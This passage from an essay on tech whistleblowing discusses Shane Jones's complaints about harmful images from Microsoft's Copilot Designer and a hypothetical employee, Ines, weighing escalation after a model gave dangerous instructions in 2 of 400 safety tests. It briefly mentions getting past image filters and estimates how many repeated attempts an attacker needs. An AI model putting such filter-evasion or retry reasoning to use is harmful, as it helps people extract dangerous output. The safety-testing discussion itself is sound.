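On 6 March, Jones wrote to the FTC and to a committee of Microsoft's board, and CNBC broke the story. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further. Microsoft said it appreciated his efforts to test its technology and again pointed to its internal channels.

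By 8 March, Copilot Designer had started blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" and refusing to show teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations, but it still produced violent car crash scenes. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* reports that Microsoft told CNBC it was adding controls to strengthen its safety filters.

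The publicity probably caused these changes. The FTC could not have investigated in two days, and Jones had reported the images of teenagers with rifles internally weeks earlier without getting the problem fixed. Microsoft may also have worried about what the FTC would do next, so his letter to the regulator could have helped. But blocking a few prompts was much less than he had asked for. AIWI's *Shane Jones* reports that Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. AIWI found no public record of whether the FTC or the board acted on his requests. Jones still works at Microsoft.

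#### Did he move at the right time?

Jones went public on 14 December, 13 days after his first report and almost three months before he wrote to Microsoft's board. De George's rule would not have permitted this. But if he had waited for the internal channels to work, he might have waited a very long time. A channel has failed if reports never reach the people who can fix the problem. He says that Microsoft's address for concerns about responsible AI forwarded messages to five people and gave him no tracking number. A senior manager for Copilot Designer told him that the office behind the address did not pass on reports about the product to the team that built it.

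His first request may have been part of the difficulty, because he wanted OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3, which no manager at Microsoft could order. A request to copy ChatGPT's safeguards would have been easier for Microsoft to accept. He told O'Brien that those safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer, but it isn't clear that he knew this in December.

Microsoft's reply in January was adequate for only one of his concerns. If his technique did not get past the filters, he should have dropped that claim, though seeing Microsoft's results would have helped. The reply did not address his separate complaint that the tool added harmful content to harmless requests. In one of his examples, the prompt "car accident" produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. This complaint was a much better subject for the press than Ines's log because anyone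 could check it by typing the prompt, and publishing it gave attackers nothing useful.

### An answer Ines still disagrees with

Ines has seven days left before the launch, and she hasn't tried the board. Her lawyer suggests writing to the director who chairs its safety committee and asking for an answer by noon on Monday. Ines guesses that waiting until Monday would reduce the reporter's chance of stopping the launch from 50% to 40%, so the message is worth sending first if it has more than a one in six chance of working. If she gave the director until Thursday, the day before the launch, the message would need roughly an even chance, because the reporter would then have almost no chance of stopping the launch.

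Suppose the director replies on Monday morning and attaches new test results. The safety team has repeated the test with the planned safeguards switched on, and the model gave usable instructions in 2 of 400 attempts. Under the company's published framework, any rate below 1% is a pass. The committee will now meet on Wednesday, before the launch.

Ines may still think the model is too dangerous. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 139 times would have an even chance of getting the instructions. She should send this calculation to the committee before Wednesday and ask whether the company blocks accounts that keep trying.

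If the committee considers her argument and approves the launch anyway, she has had an adequate answer. The people responsible have seen the evidence, the framework allows the launch, and she no longer has a broken rule to report. She can refuse to work on the release, resign, or ask the committee to record her objection. She can also argue publicly that AI companies should set stricter pass marks, as long as she doesn't reveal the results. She should tell the Attorney General's office about the second test, because her report said she had found none.

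If the framework instead had no pass mark and required the company to hold back any model that ever gave such instructions, a committee vote could not make the launch lawful. She would then have good reason to send the new result to the Attorney General's office the same day and ask it to act before Friday.

Ines plans to call the reporter if she gets no reply by noon on Monday, but she should speak to her lawyer again first. De George's rule would probably permit the call by then, because she would have tried everyone up to the board. It still wouldn't require her to risk her job and visa on a story that might not stop the launch.
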